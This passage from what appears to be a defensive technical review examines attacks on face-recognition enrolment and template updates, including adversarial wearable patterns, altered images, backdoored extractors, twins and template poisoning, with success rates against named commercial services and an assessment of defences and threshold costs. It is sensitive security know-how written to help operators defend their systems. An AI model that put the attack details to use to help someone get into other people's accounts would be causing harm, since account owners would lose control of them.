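*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack. The insider registers while wearing a printed pattern on part of his face, designed to move his embedding towards those of chosen accomplices. Afterwards, he and the accomplices can all pass without wearing anything unusual. In one example, registering with the pattern lowered the insider's match score from 0.66 to 0.57 but raised two accomplices' scores from 0.20 to 0.43 and from 0.18 to 0.31, leaving all three above the system's threshold of 0.24.

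The table shows how often the attack worked. It counts as a success only if every accomplice passes.

| Accomplices | Extractor known to the attackers | Unfamiliar research extractor | Commercial system, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% | 86–87% |
| 2 | 87% | 71% | 41–47% |
| 3 | 69% | 34% | 2% or less |

The first two columns are averages over several extractors. They come from digital simulations in which the researchers picked accomplices who already resembled the insider and one another. For the last column, they recruited 20 volunteers and printed the patterns. The paper's headline figures for two accomplices, 100% with a known extractor and 79% with an unfamiliar one, are the best results for any single extractor. In very bright light, the success rate against a commercial system dropped to nearly 10%.

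None of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested worked well. The attack with one accomplice still succeeded 79% of the time against detectors designed to find printed patterns in general image recognition, compared with 97% to 100% against the same extractor without them. Raising the match threshold was worse, because it mainly hurt honest users. At a threshold of 0.6, the system rejected nearly 40% of them, and the attack could still succeed.

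They also propose combining several extractors, training extractors to keep different people's features further apart, and adding older, hand-designed image measurements that they expect the pattern won't fool. They give no test results for these ideas.

A trusted reference doesn't help much either. The insider wants the system to recognise him every day without the pattern, so his disguised photo must still resemble his real face. In the example above, a passport portrait might score 0.57 instead of the 0.66 an honest user's would score, a difference well within the variation caused by age or lighting. The best defence is probably somebody who looks at the face, but this is rarer than it should be. Of 52 people whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, about 85% said that nobody had supervised their registration.

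### An item that anyone can wear

Chen, Shen and colleagues call their insider attack FIBA. Unlike UniID, it requires the accomplices to wear the insider's item at login, but it doesn't require photos of them in advance. The attack works because the item covers the features the extractor relies on most and replaces them with its own. Different people wearing it often had a similarity of about 0.7, which is higher than the similarity between two genuine photos of one person in the examples used here.

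Chen, Shen and colleagues tested five commercial services. They used 500 images of celebrities for the digital test. For the physical test, they printed the items for five volunteers, who registered. Five other people then tried to log in, giving 25 pairs.

| Service | Success with digital images | Success with printed items |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
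| Tencent | 43% | 32% |
| Huawei | 19% | 8% |

The researchers suspect that Tencent and Huawei use more robust extractors or some detection method. With only 25 pairs per service, the results are rough, but the difference between 96% and 8% is far too large to be chance. A buyer choosing a supplier could reasonably ask for such a test.

The paper also reports attacks on three devices with built-in liveness checks. The attack always worked on one device and succeeded in 20% of attempts on another. For the third, the paper gives a success rate of 42%, but its count of 13 successes in 25 attempts would be 52%. When the attackers also wore ordinary face masks, the attack succeeded every time on all three devices. The mask hides the rest of the wearer's own face, so the extractor has little to use except the item. Asking people to take off their masks is therefore an easy and useful precaution,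 though it wouldn't have protected the device on which the attack always worked.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested one defence, a form of adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs designed to fool it. They looked for a small alteration that made many different faces look alike to the extractor, then trained the extractor to keep those faces apart. At first, the similarity between people wearing the item fell. As training continued, the extractor got worse at recognising ordinary faces, and the similarity rose again. Eventually its accuracy collapsed. It may be possible to stop training at a good moment, but the experiment gives little reason to expect strong protection without worse recognition of genuine users.

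Comparing registration photos with a trusted reference should work better here than against UniID. If the item alone gives two strangers a similarity of 0.7, then in the ideal geometry a wearer's disguised and undisguised faces have a similarity of at most 0.55. Real photos would score lower. The insider could blame the low score on an old passport picture, so the service should also ask for a live photo with nothing on the face and compare the other photos with it. Some honest people can't easily provide one, for instance because they wear a medical dressing or a religious covering, and they will need another way to register.

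Large AI models that answer questions about pictures could also look for strange items. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five such models vote on whether an image contained a suspicious sticker, make-up pattern or accessory. The majority vote identified every poisoned image. Those images were planted in an extractor's training data, but a service could ask the same question about a registration photo. An advantage is that the check doesn't depend on the extractor the item is meant to fool. An operator would first have to measure how many honest people with unusual glasses or heavy make-up it flags.

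### Digitally altered images

An attacker who can submit a file can alter its pixels instead of wearing a disguise. Small changes that people hardly notice can still move the embedding. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated an early attack of this kind on a login system that used FaceNet and a support vector machine. They added a single altered image to the classifier's training data, and the most successful attacks raised the system's error rate above 50%. Such classifiers are especially vulnerable because one badly placed example can shift the boundary they learn, whereas one image in an average of ten photos has only a tenth of the weight.

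Detectors for altered images have since become quite good. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition in which teams trained detectors on ten kinds of alteration. The organisers then tested the detectors on four kinds, three of them new to the teams, using high-quality portraits similar to visa photos.

| Detector | Altered images missed | Genuine images flagged |
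|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |

A fifth entry flagged nothing at all, so it never stopped an honest user and missed every attack.

BioLab-0 won with a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten kinds of alteration separately, then added up the scores to decide whether an image was altered at all. But Team-Roma's detector may be the better choice for a registration service. If errors on different photos were independent, BioLab-0 would flag at least one photo in about 30% of honest ten-photo sets, compared with about 4% for Team-Roma. Team-Roma's network processed several versions of each image, including compressed and grey ones, which probably helped it learn what normal photos look like.

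Most of the difference in missed attacks came from one alteration, a grid of black lines laid over the face. Team-Roma's detector ranked an image with this grid as more suspicious than a genuine one only 77% of the time, compared with more than 93% for the other detectors shown in the table. This weakness is less serious at registration than it looks in the table, because a reviewer would notice a black grid and the organisers used it only to stop the system from recognising somebody. To let a stranger in, an altered photo has to make the system match two different people, and the top detectors recognised that kind of alteration almost perfectly.

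The competition also tested extractors meant to withstand alterations. The winning team blurred each picture slightly before computing the embedding. Attempts to impersonate another person succeeded 6% of the time with one method and 20% with another. But the system's equal error rate on unaltered photos was 4.1%, so honest users would often have had trouble logging in. By contrast, a detector that only checks registration photos doesn't change the login system's accuracy.

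Services that accept uploaded files have the most need of these detectors.

### When the extractor itself has a backdoor

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied how far one poisoned network can compromise a whole face-recognition system. They built 20 such systems, each with a face detector, a liveness check and an extractor, and put a backdoor into one component at a time. A backdoor is a hidden response to a cue such as a small pattern.

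Backdooring the extractor alone was enough to make up to 100% of comparisons between different people count as matches when both images contained the cue. The extractor's accuracy on ordinary faces stayed the same, so an operator who tests only ordinary photos would find nothing wrong. In a complete system, some of these faces failed earlier steps, particularly the liveness check, which stopped many faces with small patterns. In one system that the paper describes in detail, the attack succeeded at most 71% of the time. FIBA's item needs no backdoor and did about as well as the small patterns, but it is larger and easier to see.

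A consistency check that uses a backdoored extractor will miss a mix of people if every photo contains the cue, because the extractor makes their embeddings similar. The check still works if only the attacker's photos contain the cue, because their embeddings differ from those of the owner's photos. The researchers also tried to build a backdoor that makes a face with the cue match people without it, which would be much more dangerous for ordinary users, but it succeeded in no more than about 15% of comparisons.

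The service could add a second extractor from another developer, compute two embeddings for each photo, and stop the registration if either set of embeddings looked inconsistent. This should work well if only one extractor has a backdoor. But both could have it if they were trained on the same poisoned collection, and many extractors share public training data.

The two extractors also need separate face detectors. In some of Le Roux and colleagues' systems, the backdoor was in the face detector, which mislocated the eyes and mouth whenever the cue was in the image. The software then rotated the face incorrectly before passing it to the extractor. Extractors with no backdoor gave these tilted faces similar embeddings, and the attack succeeded up to 93% of the time. A second extractor that received the same tilted images might also give them similar embeddings.

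A second extractor is less useful against the other attacks. A morph contains both faces, so a better extractor will often match both people too. UniID fooled unfamiliar extractors 96% of the time with one accomplice but only 34% with three, so a second extractor might limit how many people an insider can let in. Against FIBA, the benefit depends on which extractor is added. One that resists the item as well as Huawei's service did would stop most attempts, while one like Face++ would stop hardly any. A second extractor is more promising against small digital alterations, which usually transfer less well between extractors.

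The drawbacks of using two extractors are moderate. If each extractor wrongly flags 1% of honest registrations, the two together flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same ones. The service also has to compute twice as many embeddings, but only at registration.

### Twins and close look-alikes

Identical twins create the same problem without any editing or disguise. If one twin plants a photo in the other's registration set, the embeddings may be as close as if every photo showed the same person, and a detector has no traces of blending to find. In a 2025 presentation, NIST showed that leading software from Idemia and Paravision wrongly matched a pair of twins and a pair of sisters. Both programs used thresholds that accept fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people. That rate comes from comparisons of mostly unrelated people, so it is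 a poor guide to the risk from a close relative.

These examples don't show how often siblings match, but the number of people who might be affected isn't negligible. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3% of US live births in 2022, though many of them are not identical and are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Ngan and Grother note that morphs of twins or same-sex siblings are also harder to detect than morphs of strangers, because the two faces are already so similar.

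NIST hopes that if developers solve the problem of telling twins apart, "the morphing problem may naturally go away". The geometry supports this, because an extractor that can separate twins has to place photos of one person very close together, and the operator can then set a threshold that an image halfway between two strangers doesn't meet. Today's extractors don't place photos of one person nearly that close together. When taken in different conditions, they can be further apart than a morph is from either of its sources.

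A trusted reference doesn't currently solve the problem, because a twin may also match the passport portrait. For valuable accounts, the service can ask for something twins don't share, such as a fingerprint, or a password the owner hasn't told the other twin.

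## Checking photos added after registration

Even a perfect check at registration covers only the photos submitted then. People age, grow beards and start wearing glasses, so a template made from photos taken in a single session matches them less well over time. Template updates reduce the resulting wrongful rejections by adding images from later logins. But they also let an attacker who had no access to the registration plant an image afterward.

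In a supervised update, the user first proves their identity by other means, such as a PIN. In an unsupervised update, the system adds any login image that matches the template well enough. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that unsupervised updates are more convenient because the user doesn't have to do anything. But the system compares each new image with a template that earlier additions may already have changed.

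### How accepted images move a template

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, were apparently the first to describe this weakness in biometrics. They studied a system that stores the average $c$ of $n$ registration photos. When a login image $x$ is similar enough to the average, the system moves the average part of the way towards it:

$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n} .$$

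If $n$ stays fixed, old images gradually lose their influence and the template keeps adapting to new ones. If $n$ goes up by one with every update, each new image counts for less than the one before.

Let $d$ be the distance between the owner's average and the attacker's, and $r$ the largest distance at which the system still accepts an update. With a fixed $n$, one image moves the average by at most $r/n$. The smallest number of images that can replace the owner's average with the attacker's is then

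$$N_{\text{fixed}} = n\,\frac{d}{r}, \qquad N_{\text{growing}} = n\left(e^{d/r} - 1\right) .$$

With ten registration photos and a distance $d$ of $2r$, the attacker needs 20 images in the fixed case and 64 in the growing case. A template that adapts quickly to changes in appearance, such as a new beard, therefore also takes fewer images to poison. Registering more photos slows the attack in both cases.

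Biggio and colleagues tested this on webcam photos of 40 people, using all 1,560 possible pairs of attacker and victim. With a fixed $n$ of ten, the system accepted the attacker's own face in 10% to 20% of attempts after five attack images, and in nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five images, it still recognised the victims about as well as it had before the attack, but after ten it recognised them much less well.

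The face matcher, an older type that summarises patterns of pixels, rejected several of the owners more than half the time even without an attack. The researchers had also set the threshold for updates so strict that none of the other people in their tuning photos could have triggered one. As a result, most users' templates never changed in normal use, so these users gained nothing from the update feature, yet the attack still worked.

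The attack in this first study relied on full knowledge of the victim's template. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended it to other matchers, to systems that store several templates per user, and to attackers who know less. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example in which an attacker who had only a similar photo of the victim needed more images than one who knew the stored template. The victim soon had trouble logging in, which might have led him to register again and undo the attack.

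Lovisotto and colleagues removed that warning sign by using modern extractors and keeping every accepted image, including the original ten, so the owner could still get in almost as easily as before. In their simulation, the attacker wears coloured glasses that move his embedding towards the victim's. Software drew the glasses onto existing photos, so the success rates below are probably higher than an attacker would achieve with real glasses and a real camera.

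### Limiting how far the template can move

A simple defence is to draw a sphere around the current template and undo any run of updates that quickly moves the template's centre outside it. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this test to *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015). The test assumes that genuine updates scatter in all directions and roughly cancel out, while an attacker's updates keep moving the centre in the same direction.

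The assumption fails when a genuine user's appearance changes and stays changed. In one of Lovisotto and colleagues' plots, photos of a man with a moustache form a cluster separate from his other photos. The sphere test could undo the updates he needs, and nobody had measured how often this would happen.

The operator also has to decide whether the sphere should move with the template. If it does, a patient attacker can take small steps and never leave it, but if it stays where it was at registration, the owner's face will eventually age enough to fall outside. One reasonable compromise is to leave the sphere in place until the user next proves their identity by other means, then draw a new one around a fresh photo.

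### Watching whether the owner's photos start to fail

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a network security program that learns what normal web requests look like and keeps updating its average. They proposed monitoring the program's false alarms instead of how far the average moves. They set aside some normal requests and regularly checked what share of them the updated program would wrongly flag. If the share rises above a limit, the program stops updating or goes back to an earlier safe state.

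They also proved how far an attacker can move the average if he supplies only a share $\nu$ of the updates. Measured in multiples of the acceptance distance $r$, the expected movement $D$ can never exceed

$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu} ,$$

because the normal updates keep pulling the average back. The formula assumes that the program accepts all normal requests, and a low limit on false alarms keeps it nearly correct when some fail. In a simulation with real web traffic, the formula predicted that the hardest attack would need 15.2% of the traffic. It failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

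Lovisotto and colleagues' FaceNet system, which accepted images within a distance of 0.96 of the average, allows a rough estimate for faces. If two photos of the same person have a similarity of 0.6 and photos of different people have a similarity of 0, as in the earlier examples, a stranger's photo is about 1.28 from the average of ten photos of the owner. For the system to accept that photo, the average would have to move about a third of the acceptance distance, so the attacker would have to supply at least a quarter of all updates. If the owner unlocks the phone 30 times a day, the attacker would need at least ten accepted images a day.

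This protection holds only in the long run. An attacker who has the phone for one night supplies every update that night, and a template of ten images can change a lot before morning. A daily cap on unsupervised updates would help and would hardly affect the owner, whose face doesn't change that fast.

Checking held-out photos is harder with faces than with web requests because each user registers so few. Kloft and Laskov used 500 held-out requests and a failure limit of 0.5%. A user who registers ten photos might spare three, and a single failure would then be 33%. A service can still set some photos aside, although the template then has fewer photos to represent the user. Lovisotto and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that a login system has no held-out photos.

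Their stronger objection is that the owner's rejection rate barely rose in their attack, so counting rejections would give almost no warning. The same is true in the earlier worked example, where four planted photos in ten lowered the owner's score but left it far above the match threshold. An operator with an averaged template should therefore watch the scores of the held-out photos instead of waiting for the photos to be rejected. Under the closest-match rule, even the scores are useless, because an extra stored image can never lower the owner's best match score.

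### Comparing the directions of consecutive updates

Lovisotto and colleagues' own defence uses the angle between updates. An attacker wants to move the template towards his own face, so each of his images lies in roughly the same direction from the owner's average $c$. For each new image $x_i$, the system computes the difference $\Delta_i = c - x_i$ and compares it with the next one:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1} = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert} .$$

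A value near 1 means that two consecutive updates point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means that their directions are unrelated. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system removes the images.

The example with similarities of 0.6 and 0 shows what values to expect. Suppose that two new images each have an average similarity $a$ to the ten registered photos and a similarity $s$ to each other. The formula then becomes

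$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.64 - 2a + s}{1.64 - 2a} ,$$

where 0.64 is the squared length of the average of the ten embeddings. The values of $s$ in the last two rows of this table are assumptions.

| Two consecutive images | $a$ | $s$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner on two ordinary days | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Attack images halfway between the two people | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The owner, twice in the same new glasses | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
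| The owner, twice within a minute | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

A threshold of 0.3 separates the attacker from the owner on ordinary days, but it also flags the owner when they wear new glasses, because the glasses shift both images in the same direction.

The experiment confirmed this problem. Lovisotto and colleagues took 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from a collection of celebrity photos and compared the attack images with 1,132,994 genuine updates. They grouped the genuine updates so that consecutive photos shared a trait, such as a beard, a similar head angle or an age within the same three years. The table gives the test's equal error rates.

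| What the genuine photos have in common | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Head angle | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All groups together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Sunglasses caused much of the trouble with glasses. The researchers think the training data contained too few sunglasses for the extractors to learn to ignore them.

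With an averaged template and the threshold set at the equal error rate, the test flagged more than 99% of attacks at the second image, when the system still accepted the attacker's plain face less than 6% of the time. The table's miss rate of 7.7% of malicious angles would imply a detection rate of only about 92% at that point, because two images give only one angle. Perhaps the misses came mostly later in the attacks, after the test had already raised an alarm. Repeating the experiment and counting detections image by image would show whether this is the reason.

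The false alarm rate could be higher on a phone than in the experiment. The researchers shuffled the genuine photos within each group, so two neighbouring photos might come from different years. People often unlock a phone twice within a minute, in the same light and at the same angle. The last row of the worked example shows that such a pair can look more suspicious than an attack. To avoid this, a system should skip near-copies, as at registration, and compare only images from different days.

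The test is also weak because it compares only neighbouring updates. If the owner logs in between two of the attacker's visits, each malicious image has a genuine one beside it, and the angles look ordinary. Lovisotto and colleagues tested unbroken runs of attack images, so their figures don't cover this case. The system could compare each new image with all of the last ten updates, but honest users would then have ten chances of a false alarm instead of one, and the threshold would have to be stricter.

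The threshold also depends on the extractor. FaceNet's threshold worked equally well on ResNet-50, but using VGG16's threshold on ResNet-50 raised one of the test's two error rates from 7.9% to 13.9%, and to 27% for glasses. A service that changes its extractor should set the threshold again.

### When one image is enough

The angle test can't raise an alarm until the attacker has submitted two images, and for some systems that is too late. Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photos. The table shows how often this happened after one, three and ten malicious images, with the range across the three extractors. Some versions of each system gave recent images more weight than old ones.

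| Matching rule | Weight of images | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | Recent count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Closest match | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Closest match | Recent count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Classifier | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Classifier | Recent count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

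Under the closest-match rule, an attacker who can log in after adding one image has no reason to add a second. The angle test therefore works well for a template that averages images with equal weights, but poorly for a system that compares each login with every stored image. The test would also have missed the single altered image that Garofalo and colleagues added to a login system's training data.

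One image can be enough to let an attacker in, for the same reason that one morph is. In the worked example, an image halfway between two people scores about 0.42 against photos of either. With a match threshold of 0.35, the system adds that image to the template and then accepts the attacker.

An operator can prevent this by requiring more similarity for an update than for a login. Lovisotto and colleagues used the same threshold for both, which they describe as common practice because it lets the template keep up with changes. With an update threshold of 0.5, the system would reject the halfway image in the example. The most harmful image still accepted would give the attacker a similarity of 0.33, just too low to log in, so he would need a second image, which would give the angle test something to compare.

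The margin between 0.33 and 0.35 is small, and real faces vary more than in the example. A stricter update threshold also excludes many of the most useful genuine photos, such as the first ones without a beard. Biggio and colleagues used a threshold so strict that most templates never changed.

A better solution for many devices is to update the registration data only with photos taken immediately after the user enters a PIN or passcode. An attacker without the passcode then can't contribute any images. The owner doesn't have to do anything extra, because phones already ask for the passcode from time to time. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper* (2017), an iPhone required it when nobody had entered it for six and a half days and Face ID hadn't unlocked the phone for four hours. An update every week or so is enough to follow a growing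 beard.

### What a lost update costs

At a false alarm rate of 7.7%, the angle test flags about four of 50 genuine updates. That rate would be unacceptable at registration, because nearly 8% of new customers couldn't finish signing up without help. Losing an update is much less serious. The user has already logged in and doesn't notice the discarded image, the old template still works, and the next login provides another image.

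The system may lose more than four genuine images, because each alarm involves two images. If it removes both, it could lose up to eight of the 50.

Some users also lose more updates than others. Somebody who has just started wearing glasses needs the updates most and is about twice as likely as usual to lose them. If the glasses trigger the test day after day, the template never adapts, and the user keeps having to enter a PIN. After several flagged updates in a row, a system could ask for the PIN once and then accept a new photo with the glasses on. Asking for the PIN would also stop an attacker who doesn't know it.

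All this assumes that the system doesn't lock the account or alert a security team every time it flags an update. If it did, 7.7% would be far too high.

### When the attacker doesn't have the right extractor

The success rates above apply to an attacker who knows which extractor the system uses and has a copy of it. Lovisotto and colleagues also designed attack images using one extractor and submitted them to a system that used another. After ten images, the success rate was between 5% and 30%, depending on the pair of extractors and the matching rule, compared with between 77% and 100% when the attacker had the system's own extractor.

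In 85% of the pairs, the attack failed at the start because the attacker never produced images that the system would accept. In another 2%, the system accepted some images, but not enough for the attack to succeed. Attacks usually failed even when the attacker's extractor had the same design as the target. FaceNet images succeeded 22% to 27% of the time against a version of FaceNet trained on different photos, and images made with that version succeeded 9% to 14% of the time against the first.

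An attacker working entirely from outside would probably do worse than the researchers, who still used the target system to estimate which images it would accept. But they chose the pairs at random, and a real attacker may be able to choose a victim who looks like him. They also expect better methods to raise the success rate. As with morphs, an operator shouldn't rely on keeping the extractor secret.

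The early failures can help the defender, because an attacker with the wrong extractor leaves a series of rejected attempts. An attacker with the right extractor had about 80% of his images accepted when he used the researchers' estimate. A system that asks for a passcode after a few failures, and suspends updates until someone enters it, would stop many of these attacks before the first image enters the template.

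Recent research weakens the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered stored templates using only a system's accept and reject answers. Face images generated from those templates passed the system more than 98% of the time. The method needs many attempts and a way to feed in data bypassing the camera, so limits on failed logins and checks for injected data both make it harder. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) examines how many answers such an attack requires.

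An attacker who can do this can already log in without poisoning the registration data. He might still poison it so that he could later log in with his own face and no equipment.

Nobody appears to have published a new attack on template updates themselves, or a new defence, in 2025 or 2026. A survey of attacks on computer vision, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), still cites the 2015 review by Biggio and colleagues and the paper by Lovisotto and colleagues. The angle test thus remains the most thoroughly measured defence, but it was measured on extractors that are now several generations old. Newer extractors probably place photos of one person closer together, which should make genuine updates smaller. It is not known whether the directions of genuine updates also become easier to tell from those of an attacker's updates.

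### How Face ID and Windows Hello add images

Apple's Face ID uses both supervised and unsupervised updates. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may keep new face data of good enough quality after a successful unlock, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches or when the user stops matching against it. Apple doesn't publish the limits or the threshold for a near miss.

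The expiry dates are a sensible precaution that the academic systems lacked. In Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs to do nothing more once his images are in the template, but on an iPhone they would eventually expire. Apple doesn't say whether an unlock that matched only temporary data can create new temporary data. If it can, an attacker who used the phone regularly might keep his access.

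None of the success rates above apply directly to Face ID. According to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, it measures depth and infrared light as well as appearance, uses its own extractor, and requires the passcode after five failed matches. Glasses with colours chosen to fool an ordinary camera may look different in infrared.

The passcode rule has a gap, because entering the passcode doesn't prove that someone is the owner. A brother or daughter who knows the passcode and resembles the owner closely enough for a near miss could have their face added just by using the phone. They gain little at first, since they can already open it. But going by the conditions Apple lists, changing the passcode wouldn't remove the added data. The owner would have to reset Face ID or wait for the data to expire.

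In Windows Hello, the user decides when to update the registered face data, so an attacker can't gradually change the template by logging in. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* recommends a new scan for people who start or stop wearing glasses or change their facial hair. The "Improve Recognition" option adds another face template to the existing ones.

Lovisotto and colleagues describe Windows Hello as requiring a PIN or password before an update. How-To Geek's *how to improve facial recognition in windows 10*, however, says that the user can pass this step with either face recognition or the PIN, and can repeat the process as often as they like. If the face is enough, anyone whose face the computer already accepts can add more scans without knowing the PIN. It would be safer to require the PIN every time and compare the new scan with the old ones, which would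 take the owner a few seconds once or twice a year.

An owner who suspects that somebody has added a face can remove the face data and scan again. Microsoft says this keeps only the latest scan, so it would also delete any useful data on how the owner looks with glasses or in poor light.

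## Setting the threshold and handling flagged registrations

A false alarm at registration keeps a genuine person out of the account, whereas mistakenly discarding a template update barely affects the user. The false alarm rate depends on the detector's threshold. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), describes the match threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy, and the same applies to the threshold of a detector of planted photos. The detector's developer can measure which false alarm rate goes with which detection rate, but only the operator knows how much harm each kind of mistake does.

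### Most alarms are false

Suppose a service takes in 1,000,000 registrations a year and attackers poison 100 of them. The service's detector catches 95% of poisoned registrations and has a false alarm rate of 1.11%, the upper end of the range published for DEFEAT. It flags 95 poisoned registrations and about 11,100 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged registrations are poisoned.

If $\pi$ is the share of registrations that attackers poison, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

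$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F} .$$

In this example, half the alarms would be real if the detector wrongly flagged only about one genuine registration in 10,500. No published test of a planted-photo detector appears to have included enough genuine users to measure a rate that low.

### What each mistake costs

A missed attack costs whatever the attacker steals, plus the work of restoring the account. A false alarm costs staff time and lost customers. If one person in 20 gives up when the app asks for new photos, and a customer is worth $40, each false alarm costs $2 on average. Asking for an identity document takes longer and drives more people away, so suppose that this response costs $20. The expected cost per registration is

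$$\pi\,(1-D)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,F\,C_{\text{alarm}} .$$

The table applies this to the million registrations. The $5,000 cost per missed attack and the detection rates of 70% and 99% are assumptions.

| Setting of the detector | Attacks missed | Genuine users stopped | Total cost at $2 per false alarm | Total cost at $20 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
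| 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 30 | 1,000 | $152,000 | $170,000 |
| 95% detection, 1.11% false alarms | 5 | 11,100 | $47,000 | $247,000 |
| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 1 | 50,000 | $105,000 | $1,005,000 |

The best setting depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it only asks for new photos, 95% detection is cheapest. If it asks for a document, 70% detection is cheaper, and the most sensitive setting costs twice as much as having no detector.

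Making the detector more sensitive is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{\Delta D}{\Delta F} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{alarm}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}} .$$

If each false alarm costs $2, the right-hand side is about 4, so accepting one more percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile only if detection rises by at least four points. At $20 per false alarm, detection has to rise by at least 40 points.

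The attack rate is the least certain number, and it matters as much as the costs. If attackers poison ten registrations in a million instead of 100, the required gain is ten times as high. An operator who can't estimate the rate could instead set the threshold by how many flagged registrations the staff can handle. A team that handles 20 per working day gets through about 5,000 a year, which limits the false alarm rate to 0.5% for a million registrations a year.

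The two costs may also fall on different people. If the account owner bears most of the loss from an attack, a service that counts only its own expenses will choose a threshold that is too lenient.

### Checking only the risky registrations

A registration deserves more suspicion if, for example, the user uploads files instead of using the camera, or replaces the photos just after a password reset. Suppose that 2% of registrations show such signs, and that these include 60 of the 100 attacks.

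| Where the service uses the detector | Attacks caught | Genuine users stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registrations, 95% detection | 95 | 11,100 | 0.8% |
| Risky registrations only, 95% detection | 57 | 220 | 20% |
| 95% detection for risky registrations, 70% for the rest | 85 | 1,200 | 7% |

Restricting the detector to risky registrations avoids stopping almost 11,000 genuine people but misses 38 more attacks. Using both settings looks like the best compromise here, because it catches 85 attacks and stops about a ninth as many genuine users as applying the sensitive setting to everybody.

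The result depends on how well the signs pick out attacks. An attacker who knows the signs can avoid some of them, for example by waiting a month after the password reset. The risky group may also have a higher false alarm rate than usual, because people with a broken camera or an old phone are more likely to upload files, and their photos probably vary more.

### Forty-five chances to fail

A detector that compares every pair of photos can stop many more people than the error rate for a single pair suggests. Suppose two photos of the same person fail to match only 0.2% of the time, and the service flags a set of ten photos if any of its 45 pairs fails. If the failures are independent, the share of genuine users it stops is

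$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{45} \approx 8.6\% .$$

Grother uses the same formula for searches. A casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats can expect about five false alarms a day, even at a false match rate of one in a million.

But failures within one registration set are rarely independent. Suppose one photo in a thousand is so poor that it matches none of the others, and all other genuine pairs match. A pair still fails 0.2% of the time, because either of its photos may be the poor one, but only about 1% of ten-photo sets contain a poor photo. The same error rate per pair can stop 1% of genuine users if the failures cluster this way, or 8.6% if they are independent, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate on whole sets.

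In NIST's March 2026 update, which covered more than 350 algorithms, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photos failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With 45 pairs per registration, that rate would stop 39% of genuine users if failures were independent, and about 5% if each affected user had one poor photo that matched none of their others. Border photos come from different occasions and vary in quality, so pairs from one registration session should fail considerably less often.

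The check also doesn't need a threshold as strict as the one for login. A stranger trying to log in may need only one chance match, but a planted photo has to match all the owner's photos to pass the lowest-pair rule. Dai and colleagues found that only 1% of pairs of photos from different people scored above 0.108. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore expose nearly all unrelated attackers, and fewer genuine pairs would fail than at a login threshold of 0.35. The main drawback of the lower threshold is that look-alikes and morphs can pass more easily.

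Another way to reduce false alarms is to require at least two failed pairs. If each pair fails independently 0.2% of the time, this cuts the false alarm rate from 8.6% to about 0.4%. It reduces detection very little, since one photo of a stranger among ten normally produces nine failed pairs. However, it doesn't help a genuine user with one very poor photo, which may also fail against all nine others.

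### Which genuine users the check stops

People whose photos differ in age, glasses, pose, lighting or camera are the most likely to set off a false alarm. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", and gives limits of 8 degrees for tilting the head sideways and 5 degrees for turning or nodding it. Holding the phone at chest height can easily put the head outside these limits. He lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining causes of error.

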